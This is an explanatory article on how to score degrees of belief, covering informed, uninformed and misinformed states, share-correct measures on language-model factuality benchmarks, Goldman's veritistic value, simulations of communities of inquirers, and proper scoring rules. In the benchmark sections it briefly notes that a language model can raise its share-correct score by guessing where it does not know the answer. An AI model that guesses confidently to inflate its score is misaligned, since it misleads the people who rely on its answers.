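# Scoring degrees of belief: how to tell informed, uninformed and misinformed states apart

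## Three states of belief, and what a count of right answers leaves out

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly someone believes a proposition. Someone at 1 is certain that it is true, someone at 0 is certain that it is false, and someone at 0.5 leans neither way. Scoring a degree of belief means grading it against the facts. The practice began with weather forecasts, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Neither a wet day nor a dry one proves a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain wrong, so meteorologists needed another way to tell good forecasters from bad. Economists use such scores to find out what people believe, philosophers use them to explain what makes one state of mind more accurate than another, and machine-learning researchers use them to evaluate the language models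 behind chatbots.

Most tests of knowledge, such as school quizzes, surveys of voters and benchmarks for language models (fixed sets of questions with known answers), usually just count right answers. Counting is easy, and nobody has to state how sure they were. But a count gives the same zero to a person who admits to not knowing and to a person who is certain of something false, even though the second person is further from the truth and the two will often act differently.

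### Informed, uninformed, misinformed

People often report degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who is 70 per cent sure they switched off the gas. Much of traditional epistemology, the study of knowledge, works instead with outright belief, where a person either believes a proposition or suspends judgement on it. The Lockean thesis connects the two with a threshold. A rational person believes a proposition when their degree of belief in it is high enough, and suspends judgement when it is lower. On one argument for the thesis, the threshold depends on how bad a false belief is compared with how good a true one is.

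Political science has names for three states of belief that matter whenever a question has a right answer. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues define them in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (2000), a survey study of beliefs about welfare. People are informed if they hold accurate factual beliefs, uninformed if they hold no factual belief on the matter, and misinformed if they firmly hold a wrong one.

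Degrees of belief put these three states on a scale. Canberra is the capital of Australia. Someone who believes this to degree 0.95 is informed, and someone at 0.5 is uninformed. Someone at 0.05 is misinformed, because a coherent person's degrees of belief in a claim and its negation add up to 1, so this person believes to degree 0.95 that Canberra is not the capital. The states have no sharp borders. A person at 0.7 leans towards the truth without being confident of it, and which label that person gets matters little.

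Assigning 0.5 to the uninformed is partly a convention. A person who has weighed the evidence and found it balanced has a degree of belief of 0.5, but a person who has never thought about Australia may have no degree of belief about the question. Some philosophers represent vague opinions by a set of numbers instead of a single one. For a yes/no question, 0.5 is still the natural stand-in because it favours neither answer.

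For decades, public opinion researchers had grouped the misinformed with the uninformed, which Kuklinski and colleagues find understandable. Many survey questions concern facts such as the number of judges on the US Supreme Court, and believing that there are five or thirteen has little consequence. Respondents also often pick an answer they do not believe, especially when the interviewer reads out the options, so a wrong answer may as easily be a guess as a conviction. To tell the two apart, a survey must also ask how confident respondents are, which few did.

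### Two ratios, and two meanings of "accuracy"

"Share correct" is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions asked. "Share correct when answering" is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions the respondent answered, so it leaves out abstentions.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports both for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. A response that names Wout Weghorst is correct, one that names Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Share correct when answering resembles a measure used in philosophy. Reliabilists explain knowledge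 or justification by the quality of the process that produced a belief, and they sometimes describe a reliable process as one with a high ratio of true to false beliefs (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilism*).

Machine learning and philosophy use the word "accuracy" differently. In machine learning it normally means the share correct. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of factuality tests from Google, defines it that way for its test of factual recall, and uses "attempted accuracy" for the share correct when answering. Philosophers mean closeness to truth, so a degree of belief is more accurate the higher it is if the proposition is true, and the lower it is if the proposition is false. Suppose two people rightly answer "yes" to a question, one with a degree of belief of 0.55 and the other with 0.99. They are equally accurate in the machine-learning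 sense, but the person at 0.99 is far more accurate in the philosophers' sense.

### Five respondents and ten questions

Five invented respondents, each given the same ten yes/no questions, illustrate the problem with both ratios. A respondent who is sure of an answer has a degree of belief of 1 in it and gives that answer. A respondent who withholds has a degree of belief of 0.5 in each answer and gives neither.

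| Respondent | Sure of the truth | Withholds | Sure of a falsehood | Share correct | Share correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cleo | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Eli | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Share correct gives Ana and Ben the same score, 0.6, because each is right about six things, even though Ben is also certain of four falsehoods. It also ties Dev, who has no view on anything, with Eli, who is wrong about everything. Share correct when answering distinguishes Ana from Ben but ties Ana with Cleo. Both score a perfect 1, although Ana is sure of six truths and Cleo of only one. Dev gets no score because he has answered nothing, and the ratio would require dividing by zero.

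An examiner could report both ratios, and the five pairs would all be different, but they would not give a ranking. Ben scores higher than Cleo on share correct, 0.6 to 0.1, while Cleo scores higher on share correct when answering, 1 to 0.6. To rank them, the examiner has to decide how much Ben's four false convictions should count against his five extra correct answers, and neither ratio determines that.

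Near-ties of this kind occur in practice. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly, and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly. But o4-mini got 75 per cent wrong and abstained on 1 per cent, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26 per cent wrong and abstained on 52 per cent. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about 24 per cent right and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46 per cent.

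GPT-5 mini behaved like Cleo in the recall test that Cheng and colleagues ran, declining to answer 67.6 per cent of the questions. It was right on 16.0 per cent of all questions and 49.6 per cent of those it attempted. On the same set of responses, it ranked fourteenth of the fifteen models by share of all questions correct and seventh by share of attempted questions correct.

Both ratios measure answers, and people can give answers they don't believe. Suppose Dev tosses a coin for every question. He can expect to get five right, so his share correct rises from 0 to about 0.5, well above Cleo's 0.1, although he has learned nothing and his degrees of belief have not changed. His accuracy has risen in the machine-learning sense but is unchanged in the philosophers' sense. OpenAI makes a similar point about a model that does not know someone's birthday. If it guesses, it has a 1 in 365 chance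 of being marked correct, but if it admits ignorance, it has no chance.

Forbidding abstention would help somewhat. If all five had to answer every question and tossed a coin wherever they had no view, Ana could expect eight right answers and Ben six, while Dev could expect five and Eli none. But that order would hold only on average, and the examiner could no longer tell from Ana's paper which right answers she knew and which she guessed.

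### Why confident error can do more harm

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a friend whether he can safely take ibuprofen for a sore knee. An informed friend tells him not to take it without medical advice, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. An uninformed friend says she doesn't know, so he calls the pharmacist. A misinformed friend assures him that it is safe, and he takes the tablets. A count of right answers would give both the uninformed and the misinformed friend zero, even though only the misinformed friend put him in danger.

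The harm arises because people act on what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives a similar pragmatist argument that more accurate degrees of belief should lead to better decisions, because people use them to make decisions whose outcomes depend on the facts. Someone who admits they don't know the answer has a reason to ask somebody else, but someone who is confidently wrong sees no need to.

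Kuklinski and colleagues reason that the guesses of the uninformed presumably scatter and cancel out across a population, whereas many of the misinformed may share the same false belief and so shift public opinion as a whole. They also expect the misinformed to resist correction, since new facts contradict something they firmly believe.

Confident error does not always do more harm than ignorance. If the man hears "I have no idea" and takes the ibuprofen anyway, his friend's ignorance has not protected him. If the combination had been harmless and a friend had wrongly told him to avoid it, her error would have left him with nothing worse than a sore knee. But there is a second reason to rank the uninformed above the misinformed, and it does not depend on consequences. If a proposition is true, the ideal degree of belief in it is 1, and 0.5 is closer to 1 than 0 is.

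### What a better measure must do

On any single question, a better measure should rank an informed person above an uninformed one, and an uninformed person above a misinformed one. Ana must therefore score higher than both Ben and Cleo, Cleo higher than Dev, and Dev higher than Eli. Whether Ben should score higher than Cleo, or even than Dev, depends on how much worse an error is than not knowing, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

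The measure should also reflect how strongly someone holds a belief. Someone who assigns a falsehood a probability of 0.6 has made a smaller mistake than someone who assigns it 0.99, and will probably abandon it more easily. Sorting responses into right, wrong and absent loses this difference. Under the SimpleQA grading of Wei and colleagues, the answer "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a response that correctly names Weghorst but adds, while admitting uncertainty, that van Dijk may have scored too.

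Unlike a count of right answers, a scoring rule responds to degrees of belief. It is a function that takes a stated degree of belief and the truth, once known, and returns a number. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.8, the rule gives her one score if it rains and another if it stays dry. Ana's ten answers would get ten scores, and her overall score could be their average. When a question has more than two possible answers, the rule takes a list of degrees of belief, one for each answer.

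A higher score is better under some scoring rules and worse under others, which treat the score as a penalty, so readers have to check which convention applies before comparing two scores. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, most recent work treats the score as a penalty. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change how the scores compare.

Under a scoring rule, a person's score doesn't depend on why they believe something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* describes Steve, who believes that the Yankees are a good baseball team because their pinstriped uniforms look sharp, and Yolanda, who believes it because she knows the team's statistics. Most philosophers would say that only Yolanda knows that the team is good, but if she and Steve are equally sure, they get the same score. It is easier to account for a question's importance, since an examiner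 can give some questions more weight in the total.

Many functions fit this description, and the choice among them matters. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that even rules that agree on the best possible forecast can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. The simplest function uses the degree of belief in the true answer as the score. The philosopher Alvin Goldman based his measure, veritistic value, on this idea.

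## Goldman's veritistic value

Alvin Goldman proposed a measure he called veritistic value, or V-value, in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), a book about which social practices help people believe what is true. He explains in *Social Epistemology* (2009) that "veritistic" means concerned with truth, as opposed to justification or rationality.

If a person believes the true answer to a question to degree X, the V-value of that belief state is X. Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, gives the example of Mary, who believes to degree 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow. If it rains, her V-value on the question is 0.8. If it stays dry, the true answer is that it will not rain, which she believes only to degree 0.2, so her V-value is 0.2.

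V-value is always relative to a question that interests the person. Mary's opinions on matters she has never wondered about don't affect her score.

Goldman also mentions a three-valued version for people who believe, reject or withhold judgement. Believing the true answer has a V-value of 1, withholding judgement has 0.5, and rejecting the true answer has 0. The two versions give the same values for anyone whose degrees of belief are all 1, 0.5 or 0, as they are for the five invented respondents on their ten yes/no questions.

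| Respondent | Sure of the truth | Withholds | Sure of a falsehood | V-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Cleo | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Dev | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Eli | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Each score is an average over the ten questions, so Ana gets (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.8. No two respondents tie, and the ranking meets every requirement from the previous section.

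Those requirements left the order of Ben and Cleo open. V-value puts Ben first, and a little algebra shows why. If someone is right about R questions out of N, wrong about E, and withholds on the rest, their average V-value is

V = 1/2 + (R − E) / 2N.

The score depends only on the number of right convictions minus the number of wrong ones. This difference is 6 − 4 = 2 for Ben and 1 − 0 = 1 for Cleo, so Ben scores higher. One false conviction cancels exactly one true one, so an examiner who thinks Ben's errors should count for more needs a different scale.

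Guessing no longer helps, because tossing a coin for every answer would leave Dev's V-value at 0.5.

In Goldman's later statement of the ranking, belief in a truth may have negative value when it is weaker than a certain point. On yes/no questions, this need not change the order. Doubling every V-value and subtracting 1 puts Dev at 0 and Eli at −1 but keeps the five in the same order.

The measure also has a history in Goldman's earlier work. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) he judged mental processes such as perception and memory by, among other things, their reliability and their power. Reliability corresponds roughly to share correct when answering. A process is powerful if it produces many true answers to the questions a person wants to settle, which is closer to share correct. In the three-valued version, V-value depends on both. If someone takes a view on a share *a* of the questions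 and is right on a share *r* of those, then

V = 1/2 + a(r − 1/2).

Cleo is perfectly reliable (r = 1), but she takes a view on so little (a = 0.1) that she scores only 0.05 higher than Dev. Ben takes a view on everything, but his reliability (r = 0.6) is only slightly better than chance. Goldman says that social practices play the same role in his social epistemology as mental processes do in his reliabilism.

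### From a person to a practice

Goldman counts many things as social practices, from asking a friend to the rules of a courtroom. One of his examples is British libel law, under which a newspaper had to prove that what it printed was true. In the United States the burden of proof falls mostly on the person who sues. In 2006 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that a report in the European edition of the *Wall Street Journal* on secret Saudi monitoring of bank accounts was in the public interest, although the paper could not prove the report true. Rulings like this affect what newspapers dare to print and therefore what their readers believe, and V-value is meant to show whether those readers end up closer to the truth.

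Goldman therefore distinguishes fundamental from instrumental value. States such as knowledge, error and ignorance have fundamental veritistic value or disvalue. A practice has instrumental value through its effect on those states. It deserves credit if people's V-value is higher after they apply it, deserves blame if their V-value is lower, and is neutral if nothing changes.

Most practices affect many people at once, so Goldman averages across people. He imagines a community of four who want to know whether a proposition is true. The proposition is true, and they believe it to the following degrees before and after they apply a practice.

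| Person | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| S2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| S3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| S4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.60 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.75 | +0.20 |

The practice has a V-value of 0.20 in this application. It has made S3 worse off, since S3 was nearly sure of the truth and now leans only slightly towards it, but the others gained more than S3 lost.

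A practice that does well in one application might do badly in a larger group, or among people who start with different opinions, so a single application is weak evidence of its value. Olsson describes the full calculation as averaging twice. The evaluator first averages the change over everyone in the community for each application, as in the table, and then averages those results over a wide range of applications. The second average is the V-value of the practice.

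### When nobody knows the answer

The calculation for the four-person community assumes that the proposition is true, but in real disputes the evaluator often doesn't know whether it is. Goldman himself raised the worry that if nobody can tell which beliefs are true, nobody can tell which practices lead to true beliefs. Olsson calls this the truth objection.

Goldman replied that a clear definition is worth having even when it is hard to apply. He argued that a company benefits from spelling out what it wants in an employee, even if the best applicant is hard to identify. Olsson thinks the analogy works against Goldman, because if the company could not check whether any applicant had the listed qualifications, it would conclude that drawing up the list had been a waste of time.

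Olsson's own answer is that an evaluator often doesn't need to know the truth. Suppose Mary asks a meteorologist friend about tomorrow's weather, and the friend is as likely to predict rain when rain is coming as to predict a dry day when it will be dry. Asking the friend is then equally good whether or not it rains. Olsson calls such practices truth invariant. An evaluator can suppose that the answer is "yes" and work out the V-value, since "no" would give the same number. Asking a friend who predicts rain every day is not truth invariant, because it works perfectly before a wet day but misleads Mary before a dry one.

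Olsson holds that nearly all the practices epistemologists have seriously discussed are truth invariant, including trusting others, lying, telling the truth and conducting inquiries. This is plausible for the practices in their general form, but less obvious for particular communities, where people may pass on alarming news more readily than reassuring news.

Many medical tests are clearly not truth invariant, as Olsson acknowledges. A test may catch almost everyone who has a disease and still raise many false alarms among the healthy. For such cases he proposes an expected V-value. The evaluator works out the V-value of the practice on the supposition that *p* is true, does the same for not-*p*, and weights the two results by their probabilities:

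V(practice) = P(p) × V(practice, if p) + P(not-p) × V(practice, if not-p).

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population has a disease, and that everyone starts out believing to degree 0.01 that they have it. A test detects 99 per cent of the ill but clears only 80 per cent of the healthy, and people who take it believe the result outright. Among the ill, the average V-value rises from 0.01 to 0.99, a gain of 0.98. Among the healthy, it falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a loss of 0.19. If the two groups were equally large, the practice would have a V-value of about 0.40. With the real proportions, it has 0.01 × 0.98 − 0.99 × 0.19, or about −0.18, so the population as a whole ends up further from the truth. This happens because people believe the result outright. If they instead adjusted their degree of belief by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for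 revising probabilities given evidence, the average would rise, though by less than a thousandth.

If the weights are only the evaluator's opinion, the result is a subjective estimate. Olsson doubts that this would satisfy Goldman, who takes the value of a practice to be objective. In medicine, the weights can often be based on real frequencies. Olsson cites an estimate that 0.3 per cent of adults in Western and Central Europe had HIV, and a figure of about 1 per cent for Parkinson's disease among the elderly.

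### Simulated communities

Goldman saw a further difficulty, which Olsson calls the computational objection. Some practices worth considering have never been tried, so they have no track record. Even where a record exists, it may depend heavily on chance. An evaluator therefore has to work out how a practice would perform across a large range of possible situations, and Goldman thought this extremely difficult.

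Olsson responded by having a computer generate the situations. He and Staffan Angere developed Laputa, a program that simulates groups of inquirers who exchange messages. Angere's *Knowledge in a Social Network* (2010) presents a formal model of this kind.

Laputa simulates a network of inquirers who all want to know whether the same proposition is true. The proposition is stipulated to be true. At each step, an inquirer may investigate, exchange messages with the people she is linked to, or both. The user sets how often her investigations give the right result, how much she trusts them and each of her informants, and how sure she must be before she asserts anything. After each step, the program uses Bayesian rules to update everyone's degrees of belief and trust.

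A message can have the opposite of its intended effect when the hearer distrusts its source. In a network that Olsson built from the Sherlock Holmes stories, Mycroft tells his brother Holmes that the proposition is false. Holmes thinks Mycroft is far more often wrong than right, so his degree of belief in the proposition rises from 0.52 to 0.82.

To evaluate a practice, the user expresses it as a condition on networks, for example that everyone trusts everyone else to a certain degree. Laputa then generates a thousand or more random networks that meet the condition, runs each one, and applies Goldman's double averaging to the change in the inquirers' degree of belief in the truth.

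Olsson first tried the program on cases where the right answer seemed clear. The V-value was zero when every inquirer's investigations were no better than chance, and also when the investigations were reliable but the inquirers put no trust in them. The V-value went up when he made the investigations more reliable and held everything else fixed.

He then compared truth telling with lying. A truth teller asserted a proposition only if she believed it to a degree above 0.9, and a liar only if she believed it to a degree below 0.1. After 100 steps, truth telling had a V-value of 0.292 and lying 0.098. The highest possible value was 0.5, because starting beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1 already average 0.5. Lying still had a positive V-value because listeners gradually learned who the liars were and began to infer the opposite of what they heard. Truth telling scored much higher because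 this inference takes time and works only against people who lie systematically.

Olsson and Vallinder (2013), in *Norms of Assertion and Communication in Social Networks*, applied the method to an old philosophical dispute over whether assertion requires certainty or only high probability. The simulated inquirers were right about 60 per cent of the time. When a network ran for only 10 steps, the threshold for assertion that gave the highest V-value was a degree of belief of about 0.92. At 100 steps the best threshold was about 0.99, and it approached 1 as the number of steps grew. Olsson and Vallinder suggest that people with plenty of time do better to rely on their own investigations, whereas people with little time need information from others, even if it is less dependable. The threshold near 0.99 remained best under most changes to the other settings, but not all. When everyone already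 leaned towards the truth, with a degree of belief of 0.7, a lower threshold did better because most of the messages it let through were true.

More surprisingly, communication can lower a group's V-value. In *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, Angere and Olsson (2017) simulated groups of 25 researchers whose opinions started near 0.5. Groups that did not communicate had a V-value roughly five times as high as groups in which everyone could talk to everyone. In a densely connected group, a majority that happens to start slightly on the wrong side sends out many false messages. Some members then start to distrust their own investigations, which might otherwise have corrected them.

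The harm came largely from repetition. Angere and Olsson added a rule that people may repeat a claim to someone only if their own investigation has since given them new support for it. With that rule and a high threshold for assertion, more communication never lowered V-value.

These two studies don't fully agree. Olsson and Vallinder found that, given a reasonable threshold, some communication was always better than none. Angere and Olsson's unrestricted groups did best without any communication, whatever the threshold. The setups differed in group size and in how widely opinions varied at the start, among other things. A V-value from Laputa therefore describes a practice under particular conditions and may not hold under others. Olsson also warns that another updating rule, a minor design decision or a programming error could change the output.

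Later work has applied the approach to other questions. In one paper, Olsson considers two equally competent people who do the same sum in their heads and get different answers. Moving towards each other's view raised V-value only if they kept rechecking the sum; otherwise standing firm was just as good. *Revisiting Norms of Scientific Assertion with Veritistic Social Epistemology*, co-written by Ulrike Hahn and Rafael Fuchs, uses a different model, in which scientists exchange evidence. For plausible problems, the group tended to do worse when scientists chose what to share based on which hypothesis they believed.

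Michael Morreau and Olsson simulated "ranters", who never change their minds and keep broadcasting the same claim. They concluded that even ranters who only assert falsehoods do little or no harm to a group's deliberation and can sometimes help it. *Antisocial Modelling* (2022) replies to their study and raises concerns about it. A result this surprising gives us at least as much reason to examine the model's assumptions as to worry less about ranters.

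### Is true belief enough?

Like other scores for degrees of belief, V-value gives Steve, who judges the Yankees by their uniforms, the same score as the well-informed Yolanda. Goldman accepts this. In his social epistemology, "knowledge" in the weak sense just means true belief. Olsson notes that Goldman also recognises a stronger sense, which requires the belief to come from a reliable source and not be true by luck.

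Brendel (2009), in *Truth and weak knowledge in Goldman's veritistic social epistemology*, questions whether Goldman has shown that the weak sense of knowledge exists. She adds that even if it does, knowledge in this sense can be completely separate from epistemic value, which doesn't seem to fit his idea of a society's knowledge. Goldman's definitions do allow some separation, since a true belief about something that interests nobody counts as knowledge in the weak sense but has no V-value.

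Goldman replies that justification and rationality are legitimate topics, but that they are harder to define than truth and their relation to veritistic value is controversial. A measure of truth alone can at least be stated exactly. Another reply is to score the practice that produced a belief by averaging over many applications. Steve may be right about the Yankees, but judging teams by their uniforms will often mislead him, so his method scores low even though his lucky belief gets full marks.

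Some critics think this still leaves something out. Veritism is the view that accurate belief is the only thing of fundamental value in the pursuit of knowledge. Sylvan's *Veritism Unswamped* discusses one objection, the swamping problem, which Linda Zagzebski illustrated with coffee. A good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Likewise, if only truth matters, a true belief should be no better for having come from a reliable source. Yet most people think knowing something is better than being right by luck.

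Sylvan, who accepts veritism, blames the further assumption that anything other than true belief can have value only as a means to true belief or as the product of such a means. Appreciating beauty is good because beauty is good, although appreciation doesn't produce more beauty. Sylvan argues that a justified belief is similarly good because it expresses a way of valuing accuracy. If this is right, a veritist can say that Yolanda's belief is better than Steve's even though their V-values are equal.

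### Whose questions count?

Making V-value relative to interests keeps trivia out of the score. *Epistemic Normativity* (Grimm, 2009) quotes a passage in which Goldman traces people's interest in information to curiosity and practical concerns. The question of what killed the dinosaurs, for example, fascinates people who have no practical use for the answer.

But interests change, and that can distort a comparison. Suppose Cleo loses interest in the nine questions she can't answer. She is sure of the right answer to the one that is left, so her V-value rises from 0.55 to 1, although she has learned nothing. An examiner can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance. Evaluating a practice also avoids the problem, as long as the question stays the same before and after.

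Somebody has to choose the questions, and the choice affects the result. A school that teaches a lot of history will score higher on a list of historical questions than on a list of scientific ones. The definition of V-value doesn't determine which list is right.

### Does truth deserve this role?

In 2000 the journal *Social Epistemology* devoted an issue to Goldman's book. Frederick Schmitt wrote on veritistic value, and James Maffie on alternative epistemologies and the value of truth. Goldman answered his reviewers in the same volume, in *Replies to reviews of Knowledge in a Social World* (2000).

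The most radical challenge to a measure based on truth comes from social constructivists, who hold that communities make facts rather than discover them. Goldman cites the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour, who rejected the finding that the pharaoh Ramses II probably died of tuberculosis. Latour said this was impossible because Robert Koch did not discover the bacillus until the nineteenth century. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how close a community's beliefs are to the truth.

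Goldman replies that the constructivists' own work presupposes truth. They observe laboratories closely and search archives for the causes of scientific change, which would be pointless if they weren't trying to find out what really happened. He also asks what becomes of a bacillus if scientists accept it and later change their minds, or if two communities disagree about it.

Brendel is less sure that Goldman's theory of truth excludes his opponents. Goldman understands truth as descriptive success, and she argues that pragmatists and constructivists could accept that account. Most uses of V-value don't depend on this dispute, because they need only a question with an answer that is true or false, however its truth is explained.

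### What an average conceals

Even for a single question, a community's mean V-value does not show how its members' beliefs vary. Angere and Olsson compare it to a country's income per head, which does not show how income is distributed. Ten people who all believe a truth to degree 0.6 have the same mean as a group in which six are certain of it and four are certain that it is false. The mean also does not predict how a group would vote. If four people are certain of the truth and six believe it to degree 1/3, the mean is again 0.6, but a majority would vote for the false answer. Angere and Olsson therefore also report how polarised their simulated groups become and what the majority believes.

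Averages cause further trouble when groups differ in size. Dunn (2021), in *Group Epistemic Value*, considers a district with two schools, both of which improve after a change of policy. The district's average can fall even though the district as a whole has surely improved. With the numbers from one of his examples, the first school goes from 100 pupils with an accuracy score of 99 to 85 pupils with a score of 100, while the second keeps its 100 pupils and their score rises from 49 to 50. The district's average falls from 74 to about 73 because the stronger school now makes up a smaller part of it.

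Dunn prefers to add up the scores, which avoids this result. An objection is that a huge population of barely accurate people can then outscore a small one whose members are right about everything. Dunn thinks a defender of totals can answer this objection. In Goldman's four-person example the choice makes no difference, since the same four people are there before and after.

Neither method measures whether people know different things. Dunn imagines two vaccine laboratories, each with ten equally knowledgeable scientists. In one, the scientists specialise in different areas, and in the other, all ten know exactly the same things. The scientists in the first laboratory collectively know more in an obvious sense, but scoring each scientist separately and then combining the scores gives both laboratories the same score.

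The formula for a single person also has limits. When a question has several false answers, V-value depends only on the degree of belief in the true one, regardless of how the rest is divided among the false ones. Because V-value rises linearly with degree of belief in the true answer, someone who thinks an answer 70 per cent likely can expect a higher score by claiming to be certain of it.

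## Whether a score rewards stating one's real degree of belief

A forecaster thinks that rain tomorrow is 80 per cent likely, and her employer pays her according to V-value. If she announces 0.8, she earns 0.8 when it rains and 0.2 when it stays dry. By her own estimate of the chances, she can expect

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If she announces 1, she earns 1 when it rains and nothing when it stays dry, so she can expect

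0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80.

She does better by claiming a certainty that she doesn't have.

### Expected score and propriety

The two results, 0.68 and 0.80, are expected scores. An expected score is an average in which each possible score counts in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. If her real degree of belief in a claim is *p* and she states *q*, her expected score is

*p* × (score for *q* if the claim is true) + (1 − *p*) × (score for *q* if it is false).

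A scoring rule is proper if a person can't expect a better score by stating any number other than her real degree of belief. It is strictly proper if she expects a worse score from every other number. A rule that gave everybody five points whatever they said would be proper but not strictly proper. It would give nobody a reason to be honest, so most writers on the subject ask for strict propriety.

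V-value isn't proper in either sense. Its expected value is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*,

which is a straight line in *q*. If *p* is above 0.5, the line rises and the best number to state is 1. If *p* is below 0.5, the line falls and the best number is 0. At exactly 0.5 the line is flat and every number does equally well.

Philosophers usually discuss this measure as a penalty, the absolute-value score, which is the distance between a degree of belief and the truth. On a yes/no question it equals 1 minus the V-value. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), shows that this score can favor a set of beliefs that cannot all be right. His example uses a fair die and six claims, each stating that a particular face will come up. A sensible person believes each claim to degree 1/6. Someone else is certain that all six are false, although one face has to come up. However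 the die lands, the sensible person is off by 5/6 on the face that comes up and by 1/6 on each of the others, an average penalty of about 0.28. The other person is off by 1 on that face and by 0 on the rest, which gives a lower average penalty of about 0.17.

Goldman could avoid this result, though not the incentive to exaggerate, by treating the die as one question with six answers. The person who rules out every face would then have a V-value of 0.

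Joyce's distinction between estimating and guessing helps to explain what goes wrong with a linear score. A guess succeeds only if it is exactly right, while an estimate is better the closer it is to the true value. For the claim that the top card of a shuffled pack is a spade, 1/4 is a good estimate of the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), but the only sensible guesses are 1 and 0. A linear score seems to grade estimates, but a person who wants to do well on it should answer as if she were guessing.

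### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950, squares the distance. Someone who states *q* gets (1 − *q*)² if the claim is true and *q*² if it is false, and lower is better. (Some authors also add the squared error on the opposite claim, which doubles the score on a yes/no question.) For a person whose real degree of belief is *p*, the expected score is

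*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), doesn't depend on what she states. The first is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so she does best by stating her real degree of belief. Misstating it raises her expected penalty by the square of the gap between *q* and *p*.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the degree of belief in the true answer. It is ln *q* if the claim is true and ln(1 − *q*) if it is false. These numbers are zero or negative, and higher is better. The expected score is

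*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

To find its maximum, differentiate with respect to *q* and set the result to zero:

*p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = 0.

Multiplying out gives *p*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*, so *q* = *p*. The second derivative is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so this is the only maximum.

For the forecaster, whose real degree of belief is 0.8, the expected scores are as follows.

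| She states | Expected V-value (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.17 | −0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.17 | −0.54 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −∞ |

The minus infinity in the last row comes from the 20 per cent chance that it stays dry, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

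Joyce considers scores that raise the distance to some power and finds that only the square, which the Brier score uses, is strictly proper. With a power of 1.5, a forecaster whose real degree of belief is 0.8 would do best to state about 0.94. With a power of 3, she would do best to state about 0.67, because the penalty for large errors is so steep that hedging lowers her expected penalty.

A linear penalty can still form part of a proper score. Joyce, crediting the philosopher Allan Gibbard, describes how to start with almost any penalty for true claims that shrinks as belief in them grows, and use a formula to find the penalty for false claims that makes the pair proper. If the penalty for a true claim is 1 − *q*, as with V-value, the matching penalty for a false one is −ln(1 − *q*) − *q*. Someone who believes a claim to degree 0.9 then loses 0.1 if it is true and about 1.4 if it is false.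 This score is no longer symmetric, because it treats belief in a claim differently from disbelief in its negation. An examiner could therefore change the scores by asking about "it will stay dry all day" instead of "it will rain".

### Judging from outside, and asking people what they believe

Whether an improper score does any damage depends on how it is used. Economists treat scoring rules as incentives. In one of Joyce's examples, an employer docks a meteorologist's pay according to her score, so it matters a great deal whether she can earn more by exaggerating. Joyce himself wants a score that lets a third party assess how good someone's degrees of belief are. The believer isn't trying to improve the score and may not know it exists. A bad score is a criticism of her beliefs but doesn't imply that she should have acted differently.

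Goldman designed V-value for evaluating people's beliefs from the outside. The people in his community of four and the inquirers in Olsson's simulations gain nothing from a high score, so V-value can be used there even though it is improper. On a single yes/no question, V-value and the Brier score always rank two people's closeness to the truth in the same order.

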